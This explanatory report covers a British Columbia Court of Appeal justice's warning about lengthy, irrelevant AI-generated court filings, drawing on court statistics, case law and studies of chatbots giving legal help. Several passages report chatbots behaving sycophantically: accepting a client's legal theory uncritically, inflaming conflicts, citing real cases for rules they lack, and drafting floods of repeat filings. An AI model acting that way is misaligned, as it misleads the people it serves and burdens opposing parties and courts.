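# The British Columbia Court of Appeal's warning about irrelevant AI-generated court filings

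## British Columbia's courts and the people who appear in them without a lawyer

On 7 October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal warned that judges cannot give unlimited time to litigants whose AI-generated arguments have no bearing on their cases. The warning came in *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, a civil case in which a man without a lawyer told her he had relied on AI to prepare his arguments (Mach, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, 2026).

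### The three courts

British Columbia has three levels of court. The Provincial Court hears most criminal cases, small claims and many family disputes. The Supreme Court of British Columbia, which despite its name is a trial court, hears larger civil claims, divorces and the most serious crimes. The Court of Appeal reviews decisions from both, and from some administrative tribunals. It is the final court for most people in the province, because a litigant who loses there usually needs permission from the Supreme Court of Canada to appeal further. According to the Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *Annual Report 2025*, only 5 of the 43 British Columbia requests considered in 2025 succeeded.

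In an appeal, the justices decide whether the first decision-maker made an error rather than retrying the case. They normally work from the evidence already on record. The court can use only the parts of a dispute's history that bear on a possible error, though a litigant may feel that all of it matters. In 2025 the court allowed 97 of the 279 civil appeals it heard, or 35 percent.

At least three justices, together called a division, hear each appeal. One justice sitting alone "in chambers" handles requests that come up before the appeal is heard, such as requests for permission to appeal, for more time, or for an order that the appellant put up money against the other side's legal costs. In 2025 the court gave judgment in 352 appeals and 644 chambers applications. In 590 of those applications, the justice gave reasons orally instead of in writing.

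A party who dislikes a single justice's order can apply to have it changed, so one request may become two. Procedural mistakes also add hearings. In *Gourlie v Eide*, a November 2026 ruling in the Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *Recently Released Judgments* (2026), the appellant had asked for more time to seek permission to appeal but not for the permission itself, and had to return to chambers.

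The Court of Appeal has few judges: a chief justice, 14 full-time judges and usually five to eight part-time ones. Griffin, a judge since 2008, has been part-time since December 2024, and she chaired the court's technology committee in 2025. New appeals of all kinds rose from 788 to 957 that year. The trial courts are also under strain. Alex Mok, a Vancouver litigation lawyer, told Mach that there are too few judges for the chambers applications that come in every day, though he said this had several causes and AI was only one possible contributor. The Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's trial court, set up a working group in 2025 to reduce delay in chambers, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

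### From the registry to the judge's desk

A filing is any document a party gives the court. Under the Government of British Columbia's *Court of Appeal Rules* (2022), a person who wants to appeal normally has 30 days from the order to file a notice of appeal, which is a standard form, and deliver a copy to each respondent. The respondents are the other parties to the original case whose interests the appeal could affect. A respondent who wants to take part has 10 days to file a notice of appearance. If a respondent does nothing, the court presumes they take no position, and the other parties can stop sending them documents.

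The appellant must then file an appeal record within 60 days of the notice. The next filings are the factums, which are the parties' written arguments, and the books of evidence and legal authorities. Anyone who files one of these documents must generally deliver it to every other party.

Every document filed with the court passes through the registry, its filing office. According to the Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *Court of Appeal Procedure*, the registrar may refuse a document that does not comply with the prescribed forms, the completion instructions or the filing directives. These grounds cover a document's format and required parts, not whether its argument makes sense, so an irrelevant argument in the correct format goes through to the judge.

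The other side also has to read this material, sometimes quickly. In an application for a stay, which asks the court to put an order on hold during the appeal, the applicant may file and deliver the material five business days before the hearing, and the response is due two business days before it. That leaves about three business days to read the material, check whether the authorities support it, and draft an answer. Chambers records can be long, and in 2025 the registrar changed his filing directive to let parties file records of more than 300 pages electronically.

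Ignoring a weak document is risky for a respondent because the justice might see something in it. Amy Salyzyn, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Mach that judges and tribunal members also have an obligation to receive lengthy material and consider how to deal with it. The respondent's side and the court therefore both have to read the document, the first at the respondent's expense and the second at the public's. When a division hears the matter, three justices have to prepare. Civil appeals in 2025 took an average of 170 days from the first filing until they were ready to schedule, and another 120 days to reach a hearing.

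### How many people have no lawyer

A self-represented litigant is a person who conducts a court case without a lawyer. Mach (2026) points out in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* that Canadian courts expect such people to follow the same rules, deadlines and procedures as lawyers. Many cannot afford a lawyer, while some prefer to represent themselves.

The same article reports that 65 percent of the family cases active in 2024 and 2025 had a party who went without a lawyer for at least part of the case. In its source, Statistics Canada's *Family law cases in civil courts, 2024/2025* (2026), the 65 percent includes only cases in which at least one respondent was self-represented and no respondent had a lawyer at any stage. The share for applicants, the people who bring the cases, was 33 percent. The data cover only Ontario, Nova Scotia, New Brunswick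 and Prince Edward Island, not British Columbia, and the respondent's representation status was known in just 41 percent of cases.

There are better numbers for the appeal courts. The Supreme Court of Canada received 517 applications for permission to appeal in 2025, and self-represented litigants filed 191 of them. That is 37 percent, up from 31 percent in 2024, according to Canadian Lawyer's *SCC’s 2025 Year in Review shows slightly more self-represented litigant filings*. In British Columbia the Court of Appeal for British Columbia counts the civil appeals, including applications for permission, in which at least one party has no lawyer:

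| Year | Civil appeals filed | With a self-represented party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 623 | 193 | 31% |
| 2019 | 633 | 189 | 30% |
| 2022 | 684 | 152 | 22% |
| 2023 | 650 | 201 | 31% |
| 2024 | 648 | 226 | 35% |
| 2025 | 766 | 301 | 39% |

Part of the recent rise in the share of appeals with a self-represented party is a return to pre-pandemic levels, but the 2025 share is the highest of the decade. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of these appeals nearly doubled, while the number without a self-represented party fell from 532 to 465. Appeals with a self-represented party therefore account for all of the net growth in the court's civil caseload over those three years. In family appeals, the 2025 share was higher still, at 84 of 146, or 58 percent. The statistics do not cover AI use, so they cannot show whether AI tools contributed to the growth, and the court advises reading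 its data as a guide to trends.

In the family cases that Statistics Canada describes, the person without a lawyer is more often the respondent. The reverse is true at the Court of Appeal, where 95 percent of the 2025 civil appeals with a self-represented party had a self-represented appellant and only 16 percent had a self-represented respondent. Typically, a person without a lawyer brings the appeal and the other side's lawyer has to reply.

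Self-represented parties appeared in 39 percent of the civil appeals filed in 2025, but in 28 percent of those the court heard that year. Some of the gap is probably due to delay, because many appeals filed in one year are heard the next, and some presumably comes from people giving up or missing steps. The 28 percent is still a sharp rise from 18 percent in 2024.

Free legal help reaches a minority of self-represented litigants. In 2025 the court referred 329 of them to Access Pro Bono, an organisation of volunteer lawyers. Ninety-nine received some service, and 25 had a volunteer lawyer represent them before the court.

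### What judges owe a litigant without a lawyer

The main Canadian text on how judges should treat people without lawyers is the Canadian Judicial Council's *Statement of Principles on Self-represented Litigants and Accused Persons* (2006). The Council, a body of senior judges that handles complaints about federally appointed judges, asked judges to do whatever is possible to prevent unfair disadvantage to these people, and not to deny them relief over a minor or easily corrected defect. Depending on the case, a judge may explain the process, provide information about the law and the rules of evidence, refer the person to agencies that can help, change the usual order of evidence, or question witnesses. In the Council's view, none of this compromises a judge's neutrality, and carefully explaining the reason for it makes people less likely to suspect bias.

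The Council also expects self-represented litigants to learn the practices that apply to their case, prepare the case themselves and respect the court. Under the document, which is advisory throughout, judges have no obligation to assist someone who is "disrespectful, frivolous, unreasonable, vexatious, abusive", or who makes no reasonable effort to prepare.

The Council's Statement gained authority in 2017, when the Supreme Court of Canada endorsed it in *Pintea v. Johns*. Pintea, a self-represented plaintiff in Alberta, missed two case management conferences that a judge had ordered him to attend. The judge found him in contempt of court, threw out his claim and ordered him to pay $83,000 in costs, as the National Self-Represented Litigants Project's *Pintea v. Johns, 2017 SCC 23* (2017) recounts. He lost at the Alberta Court of Appeal, but the Supreme Court of Canada (2017) unanimously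 restored his claim and cancelled the costs. Civil contempt requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the person actually knew of the order, and the judge had not considered whether Pintea knew of two of the three orders she relied on. The Supreme Court's endorsement of the Statement was one sentence long.

The effect of that sentence is debatable. LawNow's *Supreme Court of Canada endorses a new approach to self-represented litigants* treats it as setting a national standard. But the Court decided the appeal on the law of contempt and did not spell out what should happen when a judge falls short of the Statement. The safest reading of *Pintea* is that judges should take the Statement seriously, including its limits.

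A second decision, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Hryniak v. Mauldin* (2014), puts a different pressure on judges. A group of investors had sued over a failed investment, and the issue was when a judge may decide a civil case on written evidence without a full trial. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis wrote for a unanimous court that a full trial had become out of reach for many litigants, and that judges should be readier to use cheaper procedures when these can still produce a fair result. This reflects the principle of proportionality, which holds that the time and expense of a procedure should fit the dispute, so that a modest claim is not treated like a huge one. Matthews, a Toronto lawyer who had clerked at the Court, wrote that the ruling's success would depend largely on whether judges actively managed cases with proportionality in mind.

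On 30 November 2026, the Court of Appeal ruled on the length of written argument in *Richmond (City) v Cowichan Tribes*, a group of eight complex appeals about Aboriginal rights and title. The parties had asked to file 2,335 pages in 29 factums. The court agreed that the cases needed far more than the usual length, and allowed 1,790 pages.

Proportionality began as an argument for access to justice, meaning people's practical ability to get a fair decision at a price they can afford and without excessive delay. It can also justify giving a litigant less of the court's time. The Council's Statement asks for extra patience with people who do not know the rules, but that patience takes time, and *Hryniak* requires judges to spend their time in proportion to what is at stake. These demands rarely conflict when a litigant submits a short, muddled handwritten argument, but they are much harder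 to reconcile when the same litigant can use AI to produce fifty polished pages in an afternoon.

### How an AI tool writes legal text

A generative AI tool such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. To write a legal argument, the model calculates how likely each possible next word fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This method suits legal prose because headings, stock phrases and citations follow regular patterns, but a sentence can fit the pattern and still be false, which is how chatbots come to cite cases that do not exist. Many current chatbots search the web before they answer, which helps, but they still describe real judgments by prediction and can get them wrong. Their arguments can also be irrelevant, because the model usually has only the litigant's side of the story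 and the litigant's idea of what the case is about, and when asked to support a hopeless point it will often produce several arguments. Sookman (2026), in a speech on AI and access to justice, praised chatbots for giving litigants organised analysis "complete with authoritative looking sources", but readers without legal training have little more than that appearance by which to judge the analysis.

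## What Justice Griffin wrote in 1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber

The case, cited as 2026 BCCA 399, is between a numbered company (one that uses its incorporation number as its name) and a party called Gerber. Mach focuses on what Griffin wrote about AI. She describes the case only as civil and doesn't say what the dispute was about, what the parties asked for, who won, or whether Griffin sat alone in chambers or wrote for a division. Mach reports that Griffin identified no specific AI-generated error in the parties' submissions, even though the self-represented party had told Griffin he relied on AI.

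Griffin wrote about judges' workload, which a litigant can add to without inventing anything. This sets the ruling apart from most earlier Canadian decisions on AI in court, many of which deal with invented citations or with how people behaved once caught. A legal commentary on Mondaq draws from those cases the principle that the person using the tool remains responsible, and cites *Wu v. Murray*, a 2025 decision of Griffin's court.

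### Which filings she meant

The headline of Mach's article says that courts cannot provide an unlimited audience "to AI filings", which seems to cover anything written with a chatbot. The word "irrelevant" appears in the article's web address but not in the headline. Griffin's own sentence is narrower and concerns litigants who use AI to produce submissions "that are not relevant". The warning does not apply to someone who uses a chatbot to write a short argument on the right issue. Griffin's reason for it, judges' limited time, applies equally to an irrelevant argument written by hand.

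An argument is relevant if it bears on something the judge has to decide. Griffin wrote that judges decide disputes on "established legal principles and evidence", and a sincere, readable argument can fall short on either. Two rulings that the Court of Appeal for British Columbia summarised in December 2025 show this, though neither summary mentions AI.

In *Lungu v. Cabrita*, a patient sued her doctor over a treatment. Her claims included negligence and lack of informed consent, and the court held that she could not establish either without expert evidence. Negligence cases supplied by a chatbot, however many, would not have replaced that evidence.

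The problem in *Miller v. RBC Dominion Securities Inc.* was one of legal principle. After losing a lawsuit over investment advice and then an appeal, the appellants started a new action to set the first judgment aside for fraud. Fraud can undo a judgment only if someone used it to obtain that judgment, and the court found that the alleged fraud did not meet this requirement. It upheld the dismissal of the new action as an abuse of process. A reader without legal training would probably think "fraud" is a strong argument in any lawsuit about money.

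The Court of Appeal's filing directive addresses accuracy rather than relevance. According to a Canadian Lawyer survey of how Canadian courts handle generative AI, section 7.3 of the directive reminds everyone who files material, with or without a lawyer, that they are responsible for its "authenticity and accuracy". Justice Griffin's warning also covers litigants who confirm that every case they cite exists and is correctly quoted, but still file forty pages with no bearing on the appeal.

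### What she has seen and what she suspects

Justice Griffin wrote that courts increasingly receive pleadings, which set out a party's claim or defence, and submissions that are "unduly lengthy and verbose". She said these documents are incomprehensible, use legal-sounding language unconnected to established law, and do nothing to help the person who files them. She also noted that filings have become more aggressive.

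These are a judge's impressions, not a count, but they deserve some weight because Griffin read court filings for well over a decade before ChatGPT existed. Few of her full-time colleagues can make the same comparison from the appeal bench. Chief Justice Marchand wrote in the 2025 annual report of the Court of Appeal for British Columbia that 12 of the 14 full-time judges had joined in the past two years.

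Justice Griffin was more careful about the cause, writing only that she suspects at least some of the long, incomprehensible material is AI-generated. She also attributed the angrier tone to growing AI use. A judge usually can't confirm either point, because a filing does not show who or what drafted it. In this case she knew about the AI only because the man told her.

Other causes are possible. Far more people now appeal without a lawyer than in 2022, and a judge would expect that to bring more confused filings even if nobody had used AI.

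Legal-sounding nonsense is also older than chatbots. In *Meads v. Meads*, a 2012 divorce case, Associate Chief Justice John Rooke of Alberta's superior trial court wrote more than 700 paragraphs about the pseudo-legal documents that some litigants were filing, often using material bought from people who promoted pseudo-legal theories. Those litigants had to look for such material, but now anyone can get pages of it from a chatbot, perhaps without realising that it is nonsense. Griffin's suspicion is therefore plausible, though we can't tell from her remarks how much of the trend is due to AI.

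Her comment about citations, by contrast, is a general statement about AI tools and not a finding about the submissions in front of her. She wrote that many of these tools tend to generate long lists of cases that may be irrelevant. She expects courts to spend more effort dealing with both such lists and invented material.

### How judges will spend their time

Griffin called judges "a limited human resource" who must organise their time to serve the broader public. The federal government appoints her court's judges, so the court cannot hire more when filings get longer and can only divide the existing judges' time differently.

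She concluded that judges have to concentrate on the issues that are "truly legally relevant" in a case, and "will not always have time to explain at length" why an AI-generated argument has no basis. She did not write that judges may leave such filings unread, or that a litigant will get no explanation. But litigants should expect that a judge may deal with ten pages of argument in a sentence or two. Whether reasons that short are lawful depends on the case and on the law about judges' duty to give reasons.

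This need not conflict with the Canadian Judicial Council's Statement, under which judges may need to explain the process to people without lawyers. Explaining how a hearing works is different from explaining why an argument fails. A judge can tell a litigant at the start which issues the court will decide and what evidence counts, and then dismiss the irrelevant arguments briefly. The early explanation may save time if it persuades the litigant to drop some of them.

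*Meads* also suggests why long explanations are a poor use of time here. Rooke's judgment was enormous, but later judges could cite it because it addressed standard arguments that circulated among many litigants. A chatbot writes a new argument for each user, based on that user's facts and grievances, so a judge who carefully refutes one helps the parties in that case but probably produces little that other judges can reuse.

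### Whether the remarks bind other courts

British Columbia's trial courts must follow the points of law on which the Court of Appeal bases its decisions. Lawyers call such a point the *ratio decidendi*, or reason for deciding. A judge's other comments are *obiter dicta*, things said in passing, and do not bind later courts in the same way.

Griffin's general remarks about AI look like obiter. They concern filings across the justice system, and she identified no AI error in the submissions before her, so the result does not appear to have depended on the remarks. If she had refused a document or cut a hearing short because the material was irrelevant, that would have been a decision that other judges could follow and the litigant could challenge.

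In *R. v. Henry* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada explained that lower courts should accept its obiter analysis as authoritative when it clearly intends that analysis as guidance, while commentary and examples may persuade but do not bind. If the same approach applies to Justice Griffin's obiter remarks, they are closer to commentary. They contain no test for deciding when a submission is irrelevant, set no page limit and do not require litigants to disclose AI use. A trial judge who wanted to stop reading at page 20 would have to find the power to do so in the court's rules or in earlier cases.

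The weight of the remarks also depends on who was sitting, because a division speaks for the court and can overrule a justice who sat alone in chambers. *Foster v. British Columbia*, another ruling in the December 2025 summaries of the Court of Appeal for British Columbia, shows how much judicial time this process can take. One justice ordered the appellants to put up security for the other side's legal costs. When they did not, a second justice dismissed their appeal. They then asked a division to vary the dismissal, and it refused because it found no error in the second justice's approach. The court had ruled three times without deciding whether the appellants were right about the original dispute.

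Justice Griffin's remarks can influence other judges even though they are not binding. Judges often have to decide how long a hearing should last or how many pages a party may file, and they can quote the remarks in support. The ruling is only two months old, so it is too early to judge its influence from citations. Some of its effect may never appear in citations, because a judge can keep an explanation short without citing anyone.

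### Reactions from a law professor and a litigator

Amy Salyzyn, the University of Ottawa law professor, told Mach that Griffin's comments matched what she had heard from judges and tribunal members across Canada. Some had told her that AI was adding significantly to their workload, citing very long submissions and people who were more combative with them, which lengthens proceedings. She thought the problem was widespread but perhaps not equally severe in every court.

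Salyzyn's account makes it less likely that the problem Griffin described is peculiar to her court. But it rests on private conversations, and judges who have had trouble with AI filings are probably the most likely to bring them up. The people Salyzyn spoke to may also be guessing which filings came from AI, as Griffin may be.

Other judges have described the change somewhat differently. In an August 2026 article, Mach reported judges as saying that filings had become cleaner and longer, and that they now had more to verify. They agree with Griffin about length, but "cleaner" is hard to reconcile with "incomprehensible". The judges may have different things in mind, since a filing can be neatly laid out and grammatical and still make no legal sense. Or the quality may vary, with some litigants using AI to tidy up a sound argument and others using it to produce a bad one. The first group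 would benefit from AI, and Griffin's warning would not apply to them.

Alex Mok, the Vancouver litigator, shares Griffin's worry that courts will put more resources into sorting through long or irrelevant filings, though he does not blame AI alone for the existing delays.

News reports support his caution. In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, the chief justice of Canada warned in a letter that a shortage of judges was putting a growing number of criminal and civil cases at risk of falling apart. He called the situation "untenable", Law360 Canada reported. The next month BIV (2023), a Vancouver business publication, described British Columbia's court system as clogged and covered problems including paper filing and the cost of transcripts. Lawyers appealing a decision of the province's trial court had to send the audio recordings to authorised transcribers, who often charged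 by the day, and then have the transcripts printed for the appeal judges. Lawyers and judges told BIV that AI transcription was not yet accurate enough for courts to rely on.

Transcript costs can take up the Court of Appeal's time directly. In *Bhatti v. Parmar*, decided in November 2025, a husband appealing the division of family property asked for six more months to file his appeal record and transcripts because he needed to raise money to pay for the transcripts. According to the court's summary, he had shown no merit in his appeal beyond his unhappiness with how the trial judge divided the property. The court still considered his circumstances and the effect of further delay on his wife, given his history of family violence. It allowed him about two months.

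## Why an AI-generated filing can take a judge longer to deal with

Long court documents used to be slow to write, which limited how much one person could file. A litigant with a weak case might have written ten pages in a weekend. A chatbot can draft sixty in a few minutes, but judges read no faster. Robert Buckland, a former lord chancellor (the British minister responsible for the courts), said AI had changed the "economics of litigation", according to *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026).

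### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a litigant could file either of two versions of the same argument. One has 10 pages and cites 5 cases, and the other has 60 pages and cites 40. All the cases are real, but only 3 matter, and both versions cite those 3.

The judge needs 2 minutes to read a page, 4 minutes to open a case and see whether it matters, and 15 minutes to study one that does. The opposing lawyer does the same reading, then spends an hour drafting a response on the real issue and 5 minutes explaining why each irrelevant case does not apply.

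| Minutes spent (invented) | 10 pages, 5 cases | 60 pages, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the argument | 20 | 120 |
| Checking whether each case matters | 20 | 160 |
| Studying the 3 cases that matter | 45 | 45 |
| **Judge's total** | **85** | **325** |
| Lawyer's response on the real issue | 60 | 60 |
| Lawyer's response to the irrelevant cases | 10 | 185 |
| **Lawyer's total, including the reading** | **155** | **570** |

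The long version takes the judge four more hours and the other side's lawyer almost seven more. If three justices hear the matter, the court spends twelve more hours on it. At $400 an hour, the other side's legal bill rises from about $1,030 to $3,800. Writing the extra 50 pages by hand would have taken the litigant 50 hours, at an hour a page. A chatbot might produce them in ten minutes, so the litigant has little reason to stop at page 10.

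The result depends heavily on how the judge reads. If she skims at half a minute a page and takes one minute to accept or reject each case, the long version takes 115 minutes, only half an hour more than reading the short one carefully. But she can't tell which 3 cases matter until she has looked at all 40, and a good point may be on page 47. The opposing lawyer has even less freedom to skim.

### Length

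A spokesperson for the British Columbia Court of Appeal also told Canadian Lawyer magazine's spring 2026 survey that submissions prepared with generative AI tend to be longer and harder to authenticate. The magazine reported no figures to support this, and only 21 of the 51 courts it contacted responded.

Danish judges have described the problem more specifically. Jacob Waage, the chief judge of the court in Frederiksberg, said that a party to a small dispute, such as one over a faulty car, should be able to set out its claims in three or four pages. Colliander (2026) reports in *120 sidor om en trasig bil* that such documents now run to as many as 120 pages, with long summaries of judgments, references to the EU's Court of Justice and discussions of human rights. Hearings could become 50 percent longer, according to the article. As in British Columbia, AI's role is partly suspected rather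 than confirmed.

The Danish documents came from lawyers, so legal training does not prevent the problem. In Florida, a three-judge panel criticised a family lawyer for using AI to generate "frivolous, scattershot arguments", according to *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026).

Chatbots have also become more likely to do this kind of work. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) collected 65 United States rulings against people who had given legal advice without a licence. They turned each ruling into a conversation in which a user describes a legal problem and asks for help, then tested 23 chatbots released between 2023 and 2026 on these conversations. Overall, 58.4 percent of the responses contained help that courts reserve for lawyers, such as drafting documents or recommending a course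 of action for the user's own case. Newer models gave this help more often and were less likely to tell the user to see a lawyer.

The researchers link the change to company policy. Anthropic's 2023 written principles for its chatbot told it to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. The 2026 version says the chatbot can be like a brilliant friend with a lawyer's knowledge. A litigant who asks for a written argument is therefore more likely to get one now.

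None of this explains why the argument runs to 60 pages, and the researchers did not measure length. The user is probably part of the cause. Clients pay lawyers partly for knowing what to cut. A person who can't tell which of twelve arguments is the good one will keep all twelve, because cutting the good one could lose the case and the person has nothing to lose by including the others.

### Real cases that do not help

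A real but irrelevant case can take longer to deal with than an invented one, because someone must read part of it before rejecting it. Once a search shows that a case does not exist, nobody has to consider what it decided.

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) summarises earlier research on two ways in which AI tools misuse real cases. One is "misgrounding", which means citing a real judgment for a rule it does not contain. The other is a tendency to cite precedents that appear frequently instead of the ones that fit the problem. Both are plausible results of generating text by predicting the next word. If a famous case often appears near the word "negligence" in the training text, a model is likely to name it in any argument about negligence. This could be a particular problem in British Columbia, because there is far more American legal writing online than writing about the province's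 law, but the paper's summary does not address that.

A chatbot can also answer using the law of the wrong jurisdiction. Escher and colleagues asked several generations of OpenAI's models, without mentioning a location, whether shouting "I resign" at a manager and walking out counts as resigning. The 2026 model, GPT-5.5 Pro, began its answer by assuming that the user was in California. The model stated this assumption, but a user in Vancouver could easily miss it and build an argument on California law. The National Self-Represented Litigants Project, a Canadian support organisation, now runs webinars that, according to Mach, explain that laws differ between jurisdictions and that AI tools can produce large amounts of irrelevant material.

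### Legal language without a legal principle

A judge can ask a litigant directly about a complaint like "my brother cheated me." If a chatbot turns that complaint into eight pages on fiduciary duty and unjust enrichment, the judge has to work out whether either doctrine is relevant to the facts. The chatbot usually hasn't done this, because it would need facts that the litigant didn't mention.

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models get such facts out of people. Twenty-five legal experts wrote two accounts of each of 461 Chinese and American court cases, one giving what the client believed and the other what the court found. An AI program played the client, using only the first account. The model under test could question the client for up to ten turns and then wrote a legal memo. Other AI models graded the conversation and the memo against the two accounts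 and the experts' checklists.

GPT-5.5, the best of the 26 models, wrote memos that were mostly faithful to what the client had told it but often missed the legal points that the experts thought the memos had to resolve. It scored 0.84 out of 1 for covering the facts and 0.93 for making claims that the conversation supported, but only 0.54 for addressing those legal points. It scored 0.58 for asking the necessary follow-up questions, and 22 of the 26 models scored below 0.4 on that measure.

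The study also found "legal sycophancy", a tendency of models to accept the client's version of the case and build legal support for it. In the paper's illustration, the model accepts a client's theory about why something is legally invalid, asks questions that invite the client to confirm it, and puts the unsupported conclusion in the memo. A competent lawyer would have tested the theory first. Models also did worse with clients who deferred to them or were reluctant to elaborate, and many people who go to court without a lawyer probably behave like that.

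These results come from simulated clients and AI graders, and the models wrote private memos instead of court filings. Newer models may score better. But four lawyers recruited by Escher and colleagues found the same weakness without simulated clients when they read 40 chatbot conversations about immigration, foreclosure and personal injury. They complained less about invented cases than about chatbots failing to ask for essential facts while inviting users to rely on the answers.

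Lay people struggle to verify a chatbot's legal information, and often either don't check it or ask another chatbot, according to earlier research that Escher and colleagues cite. National Magazine's *AI blindness in the courtroom*, an opinion piece about Canadian courts, compares litigants who rely on chatbots with the "Google lawyers" of a decade ago, who searched for their problem online, found something that looked like an answer and tried to apply it, often badly. But the Google lawyers had done some of the research themselves and could presumably tell a judge where they had found their answer, while a litigant with an AI-written argument may have only the conclusion.

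Judges then have to explain to litigants what the AI got wrong. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) recounts an example from Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California. A plaintiff who had slipped and fallen in a store wanted $700,000, far more than the case was worth. Goddard asked whether the figure came from ChatGPT, and the plaintiff mumbled "Well …". She went through the law, explained why the figure was wrong and suggested a lower one. This took place in settlement talks, where a judge can correct one number in conversation with the litigant. An appeal judge who receives 60 pages of similarly overconfident written argument has much more to work through.

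### Hostile tone

An angry filing takes time even if the judge ignores the insults. If a litigant accuses the other side's lawyer of dishonesty, the lawyer will want to answer. If the litigant accuses the judge of bias and asks her to step aside, she has to rule on that too. Parties who are not on speaking terms also bring more small disputes to court that lawyers would normally settle by email, such as disagreements over dates.

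Some experimental evidence suggests that agreeable chatbots make conflicts worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed an interpersonal conflict with a sycophantic AI model became less willing to take steps to repair it than people who used a less agreeable model. The sycophantic model's answers were also less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view. Yet participants rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more likely to want to use it again.

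In a lawsuit, a litigant might describe a former spouse's conduct to a chatbot, which agrees that it was outrageous. If the litigant then asks the chatbot to write to the court, the draft starts from that view. Justice Steven Hinkley of the Alberta Court of Justice also suspected that chatbots' tendency to agree plays a part in what judges are seeing, though he offered this to Mach as a guess. A family lawyer in England told the Law Gazette that AI is now a party to every case, along with the client and the opposition.

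However, the experiment studied personal conflicts, not court filings, so it doesn't show how much angrier filings have become or whether AI is the cause. Family litigants were already furious with each other long before chatbots existed. A chatbot can also make a letter more polite if the user asks, so its effect on tone may vary between litigants.

### Repeated applications

In its survey answer, the Court of Appeal was also concerned that AI could make it easier for litigants to abuse the court's processes through prolific filing. It described this as a possibility and did not say how often it had happened. People from several Canadian courts, including the Court of Appeal's legal counsel, spoke to Mach in August about litigants' use of AI, and repeat applications were among the problems they raised.

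In one American case, a Minnesota man named Donald Sauve sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge for $275,000 after a court had rejected an earlier challenge as frivolous. The court dismissed his handwritten complaint in less than a month for lack of jurisdiction, meaning that it had no power to hear the case. Three months later he filed again with help from ChatGPT and Claude. The new complaint was neatly typed and came with 50 additional filings, including a "case law synthesis", according to TechSpot's summary of a New York Times report. Better drafting does not usually cure a lack of jurisdiction, but the court still had to process the additional filings.

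The insurer Nippon Life makes a similar allegation in a US lawsuit against OpenAI. It says ChatGPT helped a woman reopen a case she had already settled and drafted dozens of filings for her. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and cannot practise law. As of June, the court had not ruled on that request, and the insurer's claims were unproven.

Before chatbots, litigants who lost an application often stopped there because they were tired or had run out of ideas. Now they can ask a chatbot at any hour what to do next, and they will usually get a list of options. Lawyers in an earlier study cited by Escher and colleagues complained that chatbots recommended next steps in a case without knowing facts that could change the advice. Each new application at the Court of Appeal starts its own round of deadlines and responses, whether or not the last one had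 any merit.

Some lawyers expect AI to start sending the demands itself. In November 2026, Law360 Canada's *AI-powered divorce* warned that "agentic flooding" could reach family disputes in Ontario. Its author, Russell Alexander, uses the term for AI generating so many requests, messages or procedural demands that recipients can't cope. In a divorce, one spouse's AI agent could ask for another bank statement every morning and draft a complaint whenever the answer is late, while the other spouse pays a lawyer to respond each time. Alexander says this could turn family litigation into a "war of technological endurance" and drive up legal fees.

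This is a prediction, not a report of what Ontario courts are seeing. The idea comes from research on public services. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) examines how AI agents might increase demand on governments by making applications easier or more rewarding, and how that demand could strain services. Family litigation has the same weakness, since one spouse can make a request with little effort and the other has to answer it. But it has a judge who can order a spouse to stop, and lawyers who can advise a client that the twentieth request needs no reply.

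Earlier predictions of this kind were at least premature. In August 2025, Slaw's *Generative AI and Self-Represented Litigants in Canada* recalled fears from ChatGPT's early days that "robot lawyers" would flood the courts, but reported no apparent flood of new filings in Canada. That judgement is now more than a year old, and the rise in self-represented appeals at the Court of Appeal in 2025 has weakened it, though nobody knows how much of that rise is due to AI.

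*AI poised to save separating families millions of dollars* (Cochrane, 2026) reports a more hopeful prediction for the same families. A study by an Ontario university and a non-profit organisation concluded that AI could produce legally accurate and fair outcomes in family disputes, in most cases in less than three minutes and at a fraction of the usual cost. Spouses who accepted these outcomes would need to file much less. But the couples most likely to accept them are probably those who would not have made many demands of each other anyway.

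### When AI makes a filing quicker to read

Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, gets through motions drafted with AI faster than ones that litigants write themselves. She told Kim that she has to watch for invented cases and other errors but can generally understand the arguments better. Documents from people without lawyers are often very hard to follow, and some are handwritten and border on gibberish. American judges have to read them charitably, looking for a valid claim even in a confused document. Kim reports that many other judges also find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on.

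Braswell has also noticed an improvement in the courtroom. People without lawyers used to mumble when she asked why they wanted a piece of evidence. Now they answer confidently after rehearsing with a chatbot. This may well make hearings shorter.

She and Griffin could both be right, as the invented numbers from the worked example show. If a confused handwritten page takes the judge 10 minutes to decipher and a clear typed page takes 2, ten handwritten pages take 100 minutes. A chatbot that turns them into ten clear typed pages saves 80 minutes. If the typed version runs to 50 pages, it saves no time, and checking the cases it cites takes longer still.

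The two judges also do different jobs. Braswell, a magistrate judge in a trial court, needs to know what happened and what the person wants, so a clear, well-organised history of the whole dispute is useful. Much of that history could be irrelevant on appeal.

Judges know whether they understood a document and roughly how long it took them, and when judges in several countries independently complain about length, the problem is probably real. They are much less reliable on whether AI is the cause. Chief Justice Marie-Anne Paquette of the Superior Court of Quebec told Mach that her court's observations are "necessarily impressionistic". Several courts require litigants to disclose AI use, but many litigants ignore the rule, and some report their use wrongly because they did not realise their tool was AI.

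Braswell says she can recognise AI from the prose and sometimes from invented cases, so she may notice the filings that sound most like a chatbot and miss the ones that a careful litigant has edited. No judge can see how the same person would have written without AI, which is the comparison that matters. A judge who deals with each motion faster can still work longer hours if people file more motions.

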